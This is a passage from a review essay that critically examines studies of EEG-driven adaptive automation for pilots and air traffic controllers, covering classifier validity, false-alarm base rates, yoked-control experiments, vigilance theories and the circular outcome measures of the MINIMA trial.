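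The usual remedy is independent component analysis, which separates a recording into likely sources so that researchers can delete the ones that look like eyes or muscles. In *Keeping pilots in the loop*, Yiu, Ng and colleagues (2025) at the Hong Kong Polytechnic University applied it to recordings of pilots in a flight simulator. Software flagged the suspect components, and the researchers inspected them by hand. They then discarded any two-second segment with extreme voltages, which left about 52 minutes of each hour-long recording. They had time for this because they analysed the data after the flights. A live system cannot wait for somebody to inspect the signal, and it must also keep operating when the data are unusable.

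Artefacts do not always make a detector less accurate. If tired people blink differently, a classifier that picks up blinks may correctly identify who is tired. But it would then be detecting blinks, which a camera could do without electrodes.

### New people, new tasks and new days

Yiu and colleagues report much higher accuracy than most work in this field. Twenty-four cadet pilots flew the cruise from Hong Kong to Fukuoka three times in an Airbus A320 simulator, once fully automated, once with automatic thrust control switched off, and once by hand. A neural network learned to identify which of the three flights an EEG reading came from. When it identified the fully automated flight, a second network classified whether the pilot was out of the loop. The best versions were right 99.18% and 99.07% of the time.

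These figures do not show that the system would work on a new pilot, because the training and test data came from the same 24 people. The researchers shuffled each pilot's recording from each flight and set aside a random tenth for testing. A test reading could therefore come from seconds before or after a training reading, with the electrodes in the same positions on the same pilot. Each flight also had its own recording, so differences unrelated to the pilot's mental state, such as how well the electrodes touched the scalp, could help the first network tell the flights apart. A fairer test would hold back all the data from some pilots, and a stricter one would also record them on another day.

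The label "out of the loop" is questionable too. Occasionally during the flight, a tablet turned red and played a cavalry charge, and the pilot had to touch it. The researchers divided the reaction times from the automated flight into a faster and a slower group and labelled the slower group out of the loop. But pilots flying by hand were nearly as slow, averaging 991 against 1,008 in the automated flight (presumably milliseconds, although the paper gives the unit as seconds). Pilots who are steering the aircraft are hardly out of the loop, so their slow reactions may just mean they were busy.

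The most useful result may be that the average reaction time fell to 858 with automatic thrust switched off, a finding that needed no classifier. *Enhancing Pilot-Autopilot Collaboration in Cruising Operations Through Task Allocation* (2025), a companion paper with the same three kinds of flight, concludes that pilots reacted faster in this condition without a significant increase in workload. This suggests which task to give back to a pilot, but not whether EEG can be used to decide when to do it. The level of automation stayed the same throughout each cruise, and the researchers have not yet connected the classifier to the automation.

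*Tracing Pilots’ Situation Assessment by Neuroadaptive Cognitive Modeling* (Klaproth, Vernaleken and colleagues, 2020) reports a result on transfer between tasks that is less encouraging than it first appears. Aircrew sat at a desk and counted rare target tones among common ones, while a classifier learned to distinguish the brain's response to the target tones from its response to the others. The researchers then applied the classifier to brain responses to alerts and radio messages in a flight simulator. A model that assumed the pilots would handle every message correctly matched their behaviour 72% of the time. Adding the EEG raised this to 87%.

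The scoring rule explains most of the improvement. When a pilot responded badly or not at all, the combined model counted as correct if the EEG classifier indicated that the pilot's brain had processed the message as irrelevant. The EEG could not lower the score when a pilot responded properly. Random guessing would therefore have accounted for about half of the remaining 28% and raised the total to 86%. A better test would check whether "irrelevant" readings were more common for missed messages than for answered ones.

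Klaproth and colleagues also warn that a classifier may need new training data before each flight, because a person's EEG changes between sessions. Their tone-counting task takes about 15 minutes, not including breaks or fitting the electrodes.

Situation awareness is probably what an overseer needs most. Smith, Endsley and Clark (2025) made a careful attempt to predict it in *Predicting Situation Awareness from Physiological Signals*. Thirty-one people spent 24 minutes on simplified cockpit tasks while wearing six kinds of sensor, including EEG and eye tracking. Twelve times, the researchers froze the simulation, blanked the displays and asked 18 yes-or-no questions. The questions tested perception (is this pump on?), comprehension (is this tank filling?) and projection (will the tank pass its limit within 30 seconds?).

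The researchers scored the predictions with Q², where 1 means perfect prediction of data the model has not seen, 0 means no better than guessing the average every time, and a negative value means worse than that. The basic models scored 0.14 for perception, 0.00 for comprehension, 0.26 for projection and 0.36 for the total. When the researchers shuffled the awareness scores so they no longer matched the sensor data, the average Q² fell below zero, so the signals seem to carry some information. EEG contributed a good deal of it. Models using EEG alone reached 0.37 for the total, and removing EEG from the full set made the predictions significantly worse.

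The test was easier than real use would be. Every participant appeared in both the training and the test data, as in Hong Kong. The researchers also averaged each awareness score with the scores before and after it, so a test score could be based on mostly the same answers as a training score. Even so, Smith and colleagues conclude that the predictions may not yet be useful for real-time intervention. The basic models failed completely to predict comprehension, and an operator who perceives everything but misunderstands it is a serious danger.

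### When lapses are rare

A detector can be accurate in general and still be wrong most times it raises an alarm. Suppose it catches 90% of the moments when an operator is inattentive (its sensitivity) and stays silent in 90% of the moments when the operator is attentive (its specificity), and that operators are inattentive 5% of the time. These figures are invented, but 90% is near the top of the 65 to 95% range that Klaproth and colleagues give as the typical accuracy of classifiers that judge single events.

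In 1,000 readings, the operator is inattentive in 50, and the detector catches 45 of them. The operator is attentive in the other 950, and the detector raises a false alarm in 95 of those. The share of alarms that are correct is:

45 / (45 + 95) ≈ 0.32

Only about 32% of the alarms are correct. With one reading a minute, a two-hour session would produce about five correct alarms and eleven false ones. If operators were inattentive only 1% of the time, about 8% of the alarms would be correct. Most alarms are false because operators are attentive most of the time, and each attentive moment is a chance for a false alarm. Perfect sensitivity would therefore raise the share of correct alarms only from 32% to 34%, while a specificity of 99% would raise it to 83%.

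Overall accuracy doesn't show any of this. The detector in the example is right 90% of the time, but a broken one that never raised an alarm would be right 95% of the time.

The harm from a false alarm depends on what the system does next. An on-screen reminder takes only a glance, but a handoff is much more disruptive because a controller who was attending to the right aircraft may miss something while catching up with the new task. After enough false alarms, controllers will probably start to discount correct alarms too.

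A miss has no visible effect until the software makes a mistake and nobody catches it. The danger is greater if managers rely on the detector and have dropped other precautions, such as regular periods of manual work. Designers can adjust the detector's threshold to get fewer false alarms but more misses, or the reverse. They need a better signal to reduce both.

### The case for using the signals anyway

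A defender of neuroadaptive automation could accept most of these criticisms and still point out that EEG provides a continuous signal even when a supervisor is only watching. The signal can also be useful without a settled theory of workload. *What do subjective workload scales really measure?* considers the pragmatic position that a measure is justified if it predicts outcomes that matter. If an EEG reading predicts missed conflicts at a radar screen, designers can use it whatever they call it. This seems right, but they have to show that the reading predicts outcomes in that particular job, since the same index can rise in one task and fall in another.

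Combining signals is a more promising way to reduce false alarms. If the system responds only when an EEG detector and an eye-tracking detector both detect a lapse, each has the 90% sensitivity and specificity of the earlier example, and their errors are independent, the share of correct alarms rises from 32% to 81%. However, the pair misses 19% of lapses instead of 10%. The true gain would be smaller because real errors are unlikely to be fully independent. A yawn or a turn of the head, for example, can disturb both sensors. Smith and colleagues found some benefit from combining the two: eye tracking alone scored 0.23 for total situation awareness and EEG alone scored 0.37, while a model that used both scored 0.48. Task data could also help, for example by showing whether the operator has looked at the aircraft that matters at that moment.

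Defenders also hope that brain signals will give a warning before performance fails. The strongest case for this may be a system that checks the brain's response to a particular alarm instead of estimating attention in general. *Disruption in neural phase synchrony is related to identification of inattentional deafness* reports that when pilots flying a real aircraft missed an alarm, their brain waves had lined up with the sound less consistently between 120 and 230 milliseconds after it than when they noticed it. If software could detect this reliably from a single alarm, it could repeat the alarm or show it on a screen almost at once.

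This use largely avoids the base-rate problem. If pilots miss 36% of alarms, as the ten volunteers did on their demanding flight, a detector with 90% sensitivity and specificity would be right about 84% of the time when it reported a miss, and a false report would lead only to an unnecessary repetition. The detector's reports would be right less often on an ordinary flight, where pilots presumably miss fewer alarms. The method also depends on the brain's response to an alarm, so if the automation fails without raising one, the operator has to notice the failure unaided.

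## Does brain-driven switching improve performance, and does the brain signal deserve the credit?

A noisy signal can still be worth using if people work better when a system responds to it. The Old Dominion and NASA researchers tested this by measuring how well people kept the drifting circle centred. People did better when the loop ran the intended way than when it ran in reverse. Finding out whether the brain signal contributed to this difference took a more careful experiment.

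### The task battery

The circle comes from the Multi-Attribute Task Battery, a computer program that imitates some of the work of an aircraft crew. Comstock and Arnegard (1992), in *The multi-attribute task battery for human operator workload and strategic behavior research*, presented it as a standard set of tasks that gives researchers close control over the experiment, scores each task separately and works with people who can't fly. It has four main tasks, each in its own window on the screen:

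- System monitoring: the participant watches lights and dials and responds when one of them leaves its normal state.
- Tracking: the participant uses a joystick to keep the circle on its target.
- Communications: the participant listens to simulated air traffic control messages and retunes the radio when a message is for their aircraft.
- Resource management: the participant switches pumps on and off to keep fuel tanks near a target level.

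Researchers can set any of the tasks to manual or automatic, which makes the battery convenient for studying automation. It is still in use. NASA's *Multi-Attribute Task Battery (MATB-II)* is a newer edition, and Vogl (2024) describes a version from the US Army's aeromedical laboratory.

The battery keeps a person busy when all four tasks are on manual. Most experiments on brain-driven switching used much less of it, so "simulated flight" in this literature often means following a circle with a joystick. Freeman left everything except tracking on automatic, and in 2001 Prinzel and colleagues used only the tracking task, along with a tone-counting task of their own.

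The usual score is the root-mean-square error, and lower is better. The software repeatedly measures how far the circle is from the target, squares the distances, averages them and takes the square root, so large misses count for more than small ones. Someone who is always 3 units off scores 3, while someone who is on target half the time and 6 units off the other half scores about 4.2, although both are 3 units off on average.

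### Negative against positive feedback

In 1995, Freeman alternated four-minute blocks of negative and positive feedback, so each participant experienced both. Because of technical problems, he had tracking scores for only 18 of his 36 participants. Their tracking error averaged 11.07 under negative feedback, about 8% lower than the 12.03 under positive feedback. Freeman called this difference "small, but significant". The statistical result was strong (F = 25.02) because the difference was fairly consistent from person to person.

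Of the three EEG formulas Freeman tested in this experiment, only the engagement index produced the expected pattern of switching, but the tracking advantage of negative feedback did not differ significantly between the three. This makes it harder to credit the index for that advantage, although with six people per formula, the test could easily have missed a real difference.

The group got the same result several more times, with both the slope rule and the baseline rule. Freeman and colleagues also moved the electrodes between the front, side and back of the head in one of the experiments they published in 2000. Tracking performance did not depend on where the electrodes were, but the difference in the number of switches came mainly from the frontal sites, which the original NASA system did not use.

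In *A Closed-Loop System for Examining Psychophysiological Measures for Adaptive Task Allocation*, Prinzel, Freeman and colleagues (2000) gave people either one or three of the battery's tasks. They report that the system affected performance, workload ratings and physiological measures as the number of tasks increased. This extension is useful because an operator with a single task needs less help.

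All of these comparisons share a weakness because they compare negative feedback with positive feedback, which nobody would install, since it takes work away from people just as they lose focus. Freeman's results therefore don't show whether negative feedback helped or positive feedback hurt. If his participants would have scored 12.0 without any brain-driven switching, negative feedback helped them and positive feedback made no difference. If they would have scored 11.0, negative feedback made no difference and positive feedback made them worse.

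Positive feedback is still a good comparison for testing whether the direction of the rule matters. In both conditions, the same people wear the same electrodes, the computer does part of the tracking, and EEG controls the timing. The comparison can't show that a workplace would be better off with the system than without it.

### The logic of a yoked control

Switching between tasks might also help people regardless of what triggers it, because a change of activity breaks up monotony. Frequent switching may also reduce tracking error by giving people more easy starts. If the computer has just been keeping the circle near the target, each manual period begins with a small error. The fixed-schedule experiments described earlier, in which people tracked best on the shortest cycle, fit this explanation. Negative feedback produces more switches than positive feedback, so it could lead to better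 tracking even if the EEG reading were meaningless.

A yoked control tests this possibility. The software records when one person's EEG switched the task and replays that schedule to a second person. If the first person's index drops 3 minutes and 10 seconds into the session and the system hands them the task, the second person also receives it at the same point in their own session, even if they are fully engaged. Both people get the same number of switches and the same periods of manual work, but only the first person's switches depend on their own brain activity. If the two do equally well, the schedule explains the benefit, but if the first does better, the timing must matter in some way.

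Prinzel and colleagues ran this test in an experiment published in 2001, with 36 students in three groups of twelve. In the first group, each person's EEG controlled when the tracking task switched. Each person in the second group was yoked to someone in the first and got the same schedule of switches. The third group got about as many switches as the first, but at random times. Everyone did two 16-minute trials. The first group did one under negative feedback and one under positive feedback, and the other two groups used schedules that came from those trials.

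The participants also wore headphones and counted high tones among more frequent low ones. The researchers used the counts to gauge how much attention people had left over from tracking. They also averaged the EEG after many tones to separate two brain responses, the N1 and the P3, from background activity. The N1 is a negative wave within about 150 milliseconds of a sound, and it tends to be larger when people are attending to the sound. The P3 is a later positive wave, measured here between 275 and 750 milliseconds, and it usually grows when people have more capacity to spare for the sound.

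### What the 2001 experiment found

Over both trials, the people whose own EEG controlled the task had an average tracking error of 8.55, compared with 11.06 in the yoked group and 10.45 in the random group. The overall difference between groups was barely significant (F = 3.31; the threshold was about 3.28). More importantly, the own-EEG group under negative feedback did better than every other combination of group and feedback, and the evidence for this was stronger. If that group's error under positive feedback was about 11, close to the other groups' scores, it must have been about 6 under negative feedback.

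The tone counts suggest an answer to the problem with the earlier comparisons. The first group counted more tones than the control groups under negative feedback and about as many under positive feedback. The gain therefore seems to come mainly from negative feedback helping, rather than from positive feedback hurting.

| Group and feedback | High tones counted (of 96) | P3 size | N1 size |
|---|---|---|---|
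| Own EEG, negative | 94.3 | 4.40 | −3.60 |
| Own EEG, positive | 83.3 | 1.75 | −5.39 |
| Yoked, negative | 87.3 | 2.20 | −3.35 |
| Yoked, positive | 85.3 | 1.99 | −4.94 |
| Random, negative | 85.0 | 2.18 | −3.21 |
| Random, positive | 84.3 | 2.10 | −3.08 |

The P3 results agree with the tone counts. The P3 was about twice as large in the first group under negative feedback as in either control group. The yoked group had the same switches at the same times, but its P3 hardly changed between the two schedules, so the schedule alone can't explain the increase.

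The N1 results are much weaker evidence. The memorandum's abstract reports a larger N1 in the group whose EEG controlled the task than in both control groups. In the detailed analysis, however, that group and the yoked group both had larger waves than the random group, and their averages were close (−4.49 and −4.15). It is also unclear which type of feedback produced the larger N1, since the written results describe it under negative feedback but the table of averages shows it under positive feedback. If the table is right, the gap between the two schedules was nearly the same in the yoked group (1.59) as in the EEG-controlled group (1.79). That would suggest the gap came from the schedule rather than from its match with the person's own brain activity.

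The workload ratings are the most striking result and the hardest to believe. After each trial, participants filled in the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire on mental, physical and time demands, performance, effort and frustration that gives a score out of 100. The first group averaged 63.7 over the two trials, the yoked group 88.0 and the random group 88.5. The first group's ratings under negative feedback were far below those in every other condition, and no other differences were significant. If the first group's ratings under positive feedback were near 88, its ratings under negative feedback must have been around 40.

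That is a very large drop for a change in timing. People spent about the same amount of time tracking under both kinds of feedback, about eight of the sixteen minutes, and the task was the same. A rating of 88 also seems very high for steering a circle half the time while counting beeps. The benefit may be real, but an effect this large from twelve people should be independently replicated before anyone bases a cockpit design on it.

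There has been less replication than the number of publications suggests. The experiment first appeared in Prinzel's 1998 doctoral dissertation, *A Psychophysiological Assessment of the Efficacy of Event-Related Potentials and Electroencephalogram*. The 2003 journal article by Prinzel, Freeman and colleagues, *Effects of a psychophysiological system for adaptive automation*, appears to report it again. Someone counting papers could easily mistake one group of 36 students for three separate studies.

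### What a yoked control can't rule out

The tracking score can be biased even with a yoked control group. It covers only manual periods, because the computer steers the rest of the time. Under negative feedback, the group whose own brain signals control the switching begins manual periods when the engagement index is low. The yoked group's manual periods fall on both high and low readings. If people track better when their index is low, the first group will score better even if the switching does not help them.

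This is plausible, since Bjegojević and colleagues found slower reactions in people with higher engagement readings. But it does not explain the tone counts or the workload ratings, which covered the whole trial, not just the manual periods. Those two measures are better evidence that the loop helped people than the tracking score, which was the experiment's main focus.

A yoked schedule may also harm performance, because it takes the task away and gives it back at moments that are arbitrary for the person receiving it. The first group might have performed better because the others were interrupted at bad times. The random group does not settle this, since its switches were just as arbitrary. A group that tracked by hand throughout would have helped, as would one with a regular cycle that people could learn to expect.

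People in the first group could also have learned, perhaps without realising it, how their own state affected the switching. The yoked participants could not have learned this because their state had no effect. If such learning improved performance, the match between brain and machine would still deserve some credit, but the system would have worked more like biofeedback training than by detecting workload and relieving it.

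Even a perfect yoked comparison only compares EEG with arbitrary timing. An engineer choosing a system would also want to know whether EEG does better than a cheaper trigger. In this experiment the obvious alternative was tracking error, which the computer was already measuring. A system that helped people whenever they drifted off target might have done just as well without electrodes. Performance triggers work badly for someone who only watches, but none of these participants was only watching.

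### Uninhabited aircraft and air traffic control

In *Performance Enhancement in an Uninhabited Air Vehicle Task Using Psychophysiologically Determined Adaptive Aiding*, Wilson and Russell (2007) studied a more complex job, supervising simulated uninhabited aircraft. A neural network used brain, heart and eye signals to judge whether each person's workload was high or low, and the system gave help when it was high. People performed better with this help than with no help or with help at random times. The improvement was larger when the researchers set the difficulty that counted as "high" separately for each person instead of using a group average.

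The random condition makes this experiment valuable because it shows that the benefit depended on when the help came. It does not show that the brain signal was responsible. The network also used heart and eye signals, and help is more useful in the difficult parts of a task. A simple event trigger that responded to task difficulty might have picked the same moments.

*Adaptive Automation Triggered by EEG-Based Mental Workload Index* (Aricò, Borghini and colleagues, 2016) is the best-known test of brain-driven switching in air traffic control. Twelve students near the end of their three years of training at France's national civil aviation school in Toulouse handled two 15-minute traffic scenarios, each of which began with five easy minutes and ended with five hard ones. Nine electrodes recorded their EEG, and a classifier trained on each student estimated workload from theta power at the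 front of the head and alpha power further back. In one scenario the system switched on extra help when the estimate passed the student's personal threshold, while in the other it only recorded the estimate.

The system helped by changing the display. When workload was high, it hid aircraft that would not enter the student's sector and showed only critical alerts. It also highlighted the aircraft calling on the radio and made collision warnings more noticeable with an animated box. The students kept all their tasks, so this was neuroadaptive support without a handoff, and the results provide little evidence about moving work between person and machine.

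The students worked faster with the adaptive display. The speed measure combined the times for seven interface actions, such as passing an aircraft to the next sector or entering a turn, and adjusted them for the number of aircraft each student handled. The improvement was only just significant (p = 0.045). Workload ratings were also lower, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.068). Aricò and colleagues later treat the ratings as confirming the benefit anyway. They ran seven tests in the main analysis without correcting for multiple testing. A standard correction would require a p-value below about 0.007, and none of the seven results meets that threshold.

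Their other main finding is that the EEG estimate of workload in the hard period was lower with the system on than with it off (p = 0.04). This evidence is partly circular, because the same measurement was used to trigger the help and to show that it worked. Hiding aircraft changes what a person sees, and alpha power at the back of the head is sensitive to visual activity, so the estimate could fall just because there was less on the screen.

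Most importantly, the experiment had no yoked or random condition, and no condition with the help permanently on, so it only compared a display that sometimes improved with one that never did. Highlighting the aircraft on the radio might help at any time. Aricò and colleagues argue that constant help could reduce workload too far and make performance worse. That is plausible, and an always-on condition would have tested it.

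In an earlier experiment of this kind, by Abbass and colleagues in 2014, four air traffic control experts used a simulator for 50 minutes with a system that combined EEG with traffic data. They felt that they performed better with the adaptation on, but the difference was not significant, and with only four participants, only a very large difference would have been.

### Later tests and the lack of pooled evidence

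In the most relevant follow-up to the 2001 result, from the same university, Bailey and colleagues found no difference in performance between people whose own EEG controlled the switching and their yoked partners. The two results may not conflict, because participants in the follow-up had more to do than track a circle and count tones. But the benefit did not carry over to this more complex task, which is closer to a real job.

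Many later projects changed the design in ways that make the brain signal harder to isolate. *Enhancing the effectiveness of human robot teaming with a closed loop system* (Teo, 2017) describes a robot that offers help without being asked, based on several physiological measures of its human teammate's workload. Combining measures is sensible because people's bodies respond differently to the same workload. However, a successful trial would only show that the combination works, and a researcher would have to repeat the trial without the EEG to find out what the EEG had contributed.

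In the attention-cue work described earlier, Karran and colleagues compared no cue, a continuous cue and a cue tied to particular events. The engagement index was lower without a cue, but it did not differ significantly between the two cue timings. The benefit of having a cue is also uncertain, because the index that drove the cues was also the outcome. The statistical test treated some 2,300 readings as independent, although readings from the same person tend to be similar, and this exaggerates how certain the result is.

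Recent work, such as Yiu and colleagues' and Cripe's, has mostly focused on detecting the operator's state and has not yet used it to control the automation.

A meta-analysis could combine small experiments into a firmer estimate, but there are few to combine. Vogl and colleagues searched for research from 2014 to 2023 on adaptive automation in aviation and found 2,555 records, about half of them duplicates. Screening titles and abstracts left 133 articles, of which 120 were reviews, design proposals or discussions that did not put adaptive automation to use. Some of the remaining 13 used no brain signal, including studies of a holographic checklist for pilots and a simulated lunar lander.

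Vogl and colleagues found the 13 studies too different to compare directly, so they made design recommendations instead of calculating an average effect. They recommend using EEG workload measures to adjust how tasks are divided, and cite the Toulouse experiment in support. But that experiment never adjusted how tasks were divided, so the recommendation goes well beyond the evidence for it.

An average would be hard to interpret even with more studies, because the benefits were measured against different alternatives. Tracking error was lower than with positive feedback, performance was better than with random help, and responses were faster than with no help. Of the experiments that found a benefit, only the one from 2001 compared switching by EEG alone with the same schedule given to someone else. It gives some reason to think that the brain signal can improve the timing of switches in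 a simple task. But it is one experiment with twelve people in each group, and later work did not find the same advantage in a harder task, which should lower confidence that it would appear in a cockpit.

### Doing the task and supervising it

All of these results concern how well people do their own part of the work. The tracking experiments scored steering when the person had the joystick. When the computer had control, participants were supposed to watch it, but nobody scored how well they watched, so the computer could presumably have steered badly for a while without affecting anyone's result. The Toulouse experiment measured how quickly students operated the interface, not whether they would have noticed that the system had hidden an aircraft they needed to see.

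Neglecting supervision could even help someone perform well on the assisted task. A person who ignores the automation completely and rests during each automatic period may return to the joystick refreshed. Their tracking error and workload rating would then be low, and they would have plenty of attention left for counting tones. Prinzel and colleagues called for research into whether the benefits extend to monitoring.

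## Does the loop keep operators vigilant?

Airline pilots spend much more time monitoring automation than steering, so Freeman tested the NASA loop on a vigilance task instead of a joystick task. In a vigilance task, people watch for rare signals over a long period.

In the tracking experiments, the loop could give participants the joystick when their engagement fell. Someone on watch has no joystick to take, so the system has to change the watch itself. Its designers must decide whether a person whose attention is fading needs more to do or less, a question that the tracking experiments avoided and that psychologists still disagree about.

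### Exhausted or bored?

Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, trace vigilance research back to 1943, when Norman Mackworth investigated why British radar operators were missing German submarines. He had people watch a clock hand that moved in regular steps for two hours and report its rare double jumps. Detection fell steeply in the first half hour and more slowly after that.

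Overload theories explain this decline as exhaustion. Looking for a rare signal takes constant effort, the effort uses up a limited resource, and the watch gives people no chance to recover. In support, several experiments have found a steeper decline when the task is more demanding, and lack of sleep seems to make it worse. According to underload theories, the task is too dull to hold attention, so people stop trying or start thinking about something else. Consistent with this, people report more off-task thoughts as a watch goes on, and some experiments have found better performance when the task was more varied or people had a second task to do.

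The two explanations call for opposite adjustments. Suppose an air traffic controller has watched a quiet screen for half an hour and is starting to miss things. If their attention is exhausted, the system should make the work easier, or a supervisor should give them a break. If they are bored, the system should give them some aircraft to handle. The wrong remedy could make the problem worse.

Grier, Warm and colleagues (2003), in *The Vigilance Decrement Reflects Limitations in Effortful Attention, Not Mindlessness*, tried to decide between the two. They asked 64 students to inspect images of electronic parts for 50 minutes. Half pressed a key whenever they saw a damaged part, which was rare. The other half pressed it for every good part and did nothing for damaged ones, a routine that other psychologists had designed to make people respond mindlessly. If people withdraw their effort during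 such tasks, the mindless version should feel less demanding. But both groups rated their workload near the upper end of the scale, far above the ratings from students who had sorted playing cards, and detection declined in both groups.

Grier and colleagues concluded that people on watch are trying hard and running out of capacity. The ratings are weaker evidence for this than they seem, because forcing yourself to attend to something boring is also hard work. Both groups also reported less engagement than the card sorters, as underload theories would predict. According to *Mapping between cognitive theories and psycho-physiological models of attention system performance*, early underload theories, which blamed low arousal, could not explain why keeping watch feels so tiring, but later versions based on mindlessness and mind wandering can.

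Incident reports from airline crews fit the underload explanation somewhat better. In the reports Prinzel describes, crews attributed lapses of attention to quiet, droning noise, monotony and familiarity, and often did not link the lapses to fatigue.

Each theory may be right under different conditions, with vigilance holding up best under a moderate load. Hemmerich and colleagues cite an experiment in which performance declined under low and high loads but not under an intermediate one, although other work has not always replicated this. A loop could in principle keep operators at a moderate load. But it would have to detect whether an operator's load was too low or too high, and a low engagement reading could come from either a bored operator or an exhausted one.

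### Changing the pace of a watch

Freeman's main experiment used the line-watching task described earlier. Seventy students, in seven groups of ten, each did the task for 40 minutes. Under negative feedback, the pace rose to 60 pairs of lines a minute when a person's engagement index fell, and dropped to 6 when the index rose. Positive feedback did the reverse.

If a low index means that attention is fading, negative feedback gives a disengaged person more to look at, which should help if the cause is underload. Positive feedback lets them rest, which should help if the cause is overload. The experiment was therefore also a rough test of the two theories.

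Two more groups were yoked controls, one for each kind of feedback. A fifth group got the positive-feedback group's rates in random order. Of the last two groups, one stayed at 6 pairs a minute throughout and the other at 60.

In the first ten minutes, the five groups with a changing pace caught about the same share of targets. The negative-feedback group caught a larger share in the last ten minutes than in the first, while the positive-feedback group fell below 50%. The groups' changes over time differed significantly (p < 0.01). A measure of how well people could tell targets from ordinary lines showed a similar split, so the negative-feedback group was not just pressing the key more often.

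The yoked groups followed the same pattern, so this is not good evidence for the loop. The negative group's yoked partners dipped at first and then improved too, while the positive group's partners also fell below 50%. The partners' brain activity had no effect on the task, yet they performed about the same as the people whose brain activity controlled it. Freeman suggested that the pattern of changes might itself produce a helpful level of arousal, but said the idea needed further testing.

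The EEG data give this idea some support. At a constant 60 pairs a minute, the index stayed between 5.7 and 5.9. In the groups whose pace kept changing, it ranged between 7 and 9 during the fast periods. Varying the pace seems to have raised the index even when the changes had nothing to do with the person's state.

Another, simpler possible explanation is the mix of paces each group saw, rather than the order of the changes. The positive-feedback group, its yoked partners and the random group all saw the same mix of slow, medium and fast periods, and all three got worse. The negative-feedback group and its partners shared a different mix, and both improved. Freeman does not report how long each group spent at each pace, but people at a constant 6 pairs a minute caught more targets than people at a constant 60. If the positive-feedback schedules included more time at 60, that alone could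 explain the results. A group that received the negative-feedback schedules in random order would have tested this.

In a master's thesis, *Psychophysiological Measures and Performance Effects in an Adaptive Sustained Attention Task*, Hadley (2001) got a more favourable result with the same three rates. The thesis compared negative feedback with a yoked group and with a group whose pace changed at random. Accuracy declined less over time among people whose own EEG set the pace. This is the clearest evidence in this line of research that linking the task to a person's own brain activity helps them stay vigilant, but it conflicts with Freeman's finding, and Hadley described the results as "initial".

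### Changing the difficulty instead

In Freeman's second experiment, the pace stayed at 30 pairs a minute and the height of the targets varied. Ordinary lines were 38 millimetres tall, and targets were 40, 42 or 44. Forty students did the task for 40 minutes, with two targets a minute.

Here "negative feedback" made the targets larger, and so easier to see, when the index fell. This helped disengaged people by making their task easier. In the first experiment, negative feedback had made the task more demanding when the index fell, so the same name referred to remedies that were opposite in terms of the theories.

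Neither remedy worked in the second experiment. Participants caught 61% of the targets in the first ten minutes and 43% in the last, and the type of feedback had no significant effect on detection. In *The Effects of Task Demand and Knowledge of Results on Operator Engagement*, a thesis that appears to report the same experiment, LoVerde (1999) concludes that the system "did not moderate vigilance performance". Half of the students were also supposed to hear a tone whenever they missed a target, but LoVerde found that the system sometimes failed to play it.

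The failure may have more to do with this design than with brain-driven adjustment in general. The system changed the target size about once every eight seconds, but a target appeared only once every 30 seconds on average, so operators never saw most of the changes. The number of changes was also about the same under both kinds of feedback. In the tracking experiments, negative feedback had produced more switches, which was the sign that the index responded to what the person was doing. Without that response, the loop was unlikely to regulate engagement.

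Freeman cites an earlier experiment, from 1973, in which Earl Wiener maintained people's performance by adjusting the target size according to how well each person had just been doing. His system needed no electrodes, but it did need enough targets to judge performance, and a controller watching reliable automation may go a whole shift without seeing one.

In *An evaluation of an adaptive automation system using a cognitive vigilance task*, Freeman, Mikulka and colleagues (2004) varied the number of distracting items in a search task. Participants looked for a green "K" among two, five or nine other items, and the target appeared once a minute for 40 minutes. Under negative feedback, the number of items rose when the index fell, which made the search harder for a disengaged person. Under positive feedback, the number fell when the index fell. Each participant again had a yoked partner.

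Only the positive-feedback group whose own EEG controlled the display showed a vigilance decrement. Its yoked partners saw the same displays and showed none, so the mix of easy and hard displays can't explain the decline. The decline fits the underload theory, because the system gave people less to do just as they were losing interest. But the results are better evidence that positive feedback harms vigilance than that negative feedback protects it, because the negative-feedback group and its yoked partners both avoided a decrement. People seem to have stayed vigilant without the loop, as long as the task varied and did not give them less to do when their attention lapsed.

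All of these brain-driven experiments came from one research group at Old Dominion University, as did a related journal article, *Effects of a Biocybernetic System on Vigilance Performance* (Mikulka, Scerbo and Freeman, 2002). The participants were mostly students with nothing at stake. Hemmerich and colleagues discuss the psychologist Peter Hancock's argument that the vigilance decrement is largely a product of the laboratory, where experimenters force people to keep watch for no good reason. They reply that drivers of automated cars and people doing military surveillance show similar declines, but they also cite a study in which mammogram readers' ability to detect signs of cancer did not decline. Professional controllers might therefore behave differently from students watching lines.

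### The MINIMA experiment

The most realistic test with professionals came from MINIMA, a project in the European air traffic research programme SESAR. The project produced Di Flumeri and colleagues' system, which again applies the remedy for underload by lowering the level of automation when a controller's EEG suggests that vigilance is falling.

Fourteen controllers from ENAV, the Italian air navigation service, took part in the experiment at a University of Bologna laboratory in Forlì. All were men, and their average age was 45. After a training session, each supervised two 45-minute scenarios based on real traffic at Munich airport, with about 100 aircraft in each. The automation stayed at its highest level in one scenario, and the EEG score determined its level in the other. The researchers randomised the order and did not reveal the purpose of the experiment until the end.

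| Measure | Fixed high automation | Adaptive automation | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average EEG vigilance score | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.0023 |
| Share of time in "low vigilance" | 60% | 39% | 0.002 |
| Fall in score from first to last five minutes | 49.9% | 21.4% | not tested |
| Eye fixations per second | 4.6 | 4.3 | 0.034 |
| Overall workload rating | 38 | 43 | not significant |

(The paper prints the shares of time as 0.60% and 0.39%, but these are clearly proportions.) The controllers also looked at new aircraft sooner in the adaptive scenario (p = 0.045). The average delay was four or five seconds in both scenarios, so the gain was probably a second or less.

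Di Flumeri and colleagues conclude that adaptive automation counteracted the decline in vigilance and that EEG is a reliable and effective trigger for the automation. Even by their own measure, however, controllers still spent more than 17 of the 45 minutes in low vigilance. More importantly, the measure may not show that they were more vigilant at all.

### One score as both trigger and outcome

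The results in the first three rows of the table are circular in the same way as the Toulouse workload result, because they come from the EEG score that controlled the automation. Anything about the low-automation mode that raises this score will look like a gain in vigilance, whether or not the controller is paying more attention to the traffic.

The researchers asked questions during the part of the training session they labelled high vigilance but not during the part they labelled low, so the classifier may have partly learned to recognise when someone is answering questions. The low-automation mode also displays questions, which could then raise the vigilance score even if the operator is no more vigilant.

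The low-automation mode also requires more mouse clicks, and it highlights aircraft that need attention. Hand movements and changes on the screen can both affect the EEG. The effect would not have to be large. Suppose that low automation added 0.15 to the score without making anyone more attentive, and that controllers spent 60% of the adaptive scenario in that mode. These figures are invented, but they would raise the average score by:

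0.15 × 0.6 = 0.09

That is the entire difference between 0.42 and 0.51.

The low p-values show that the score probably differed between the two scenarios, but not why. An artefact that affects every controller in the same way can also produce a very low p-value.

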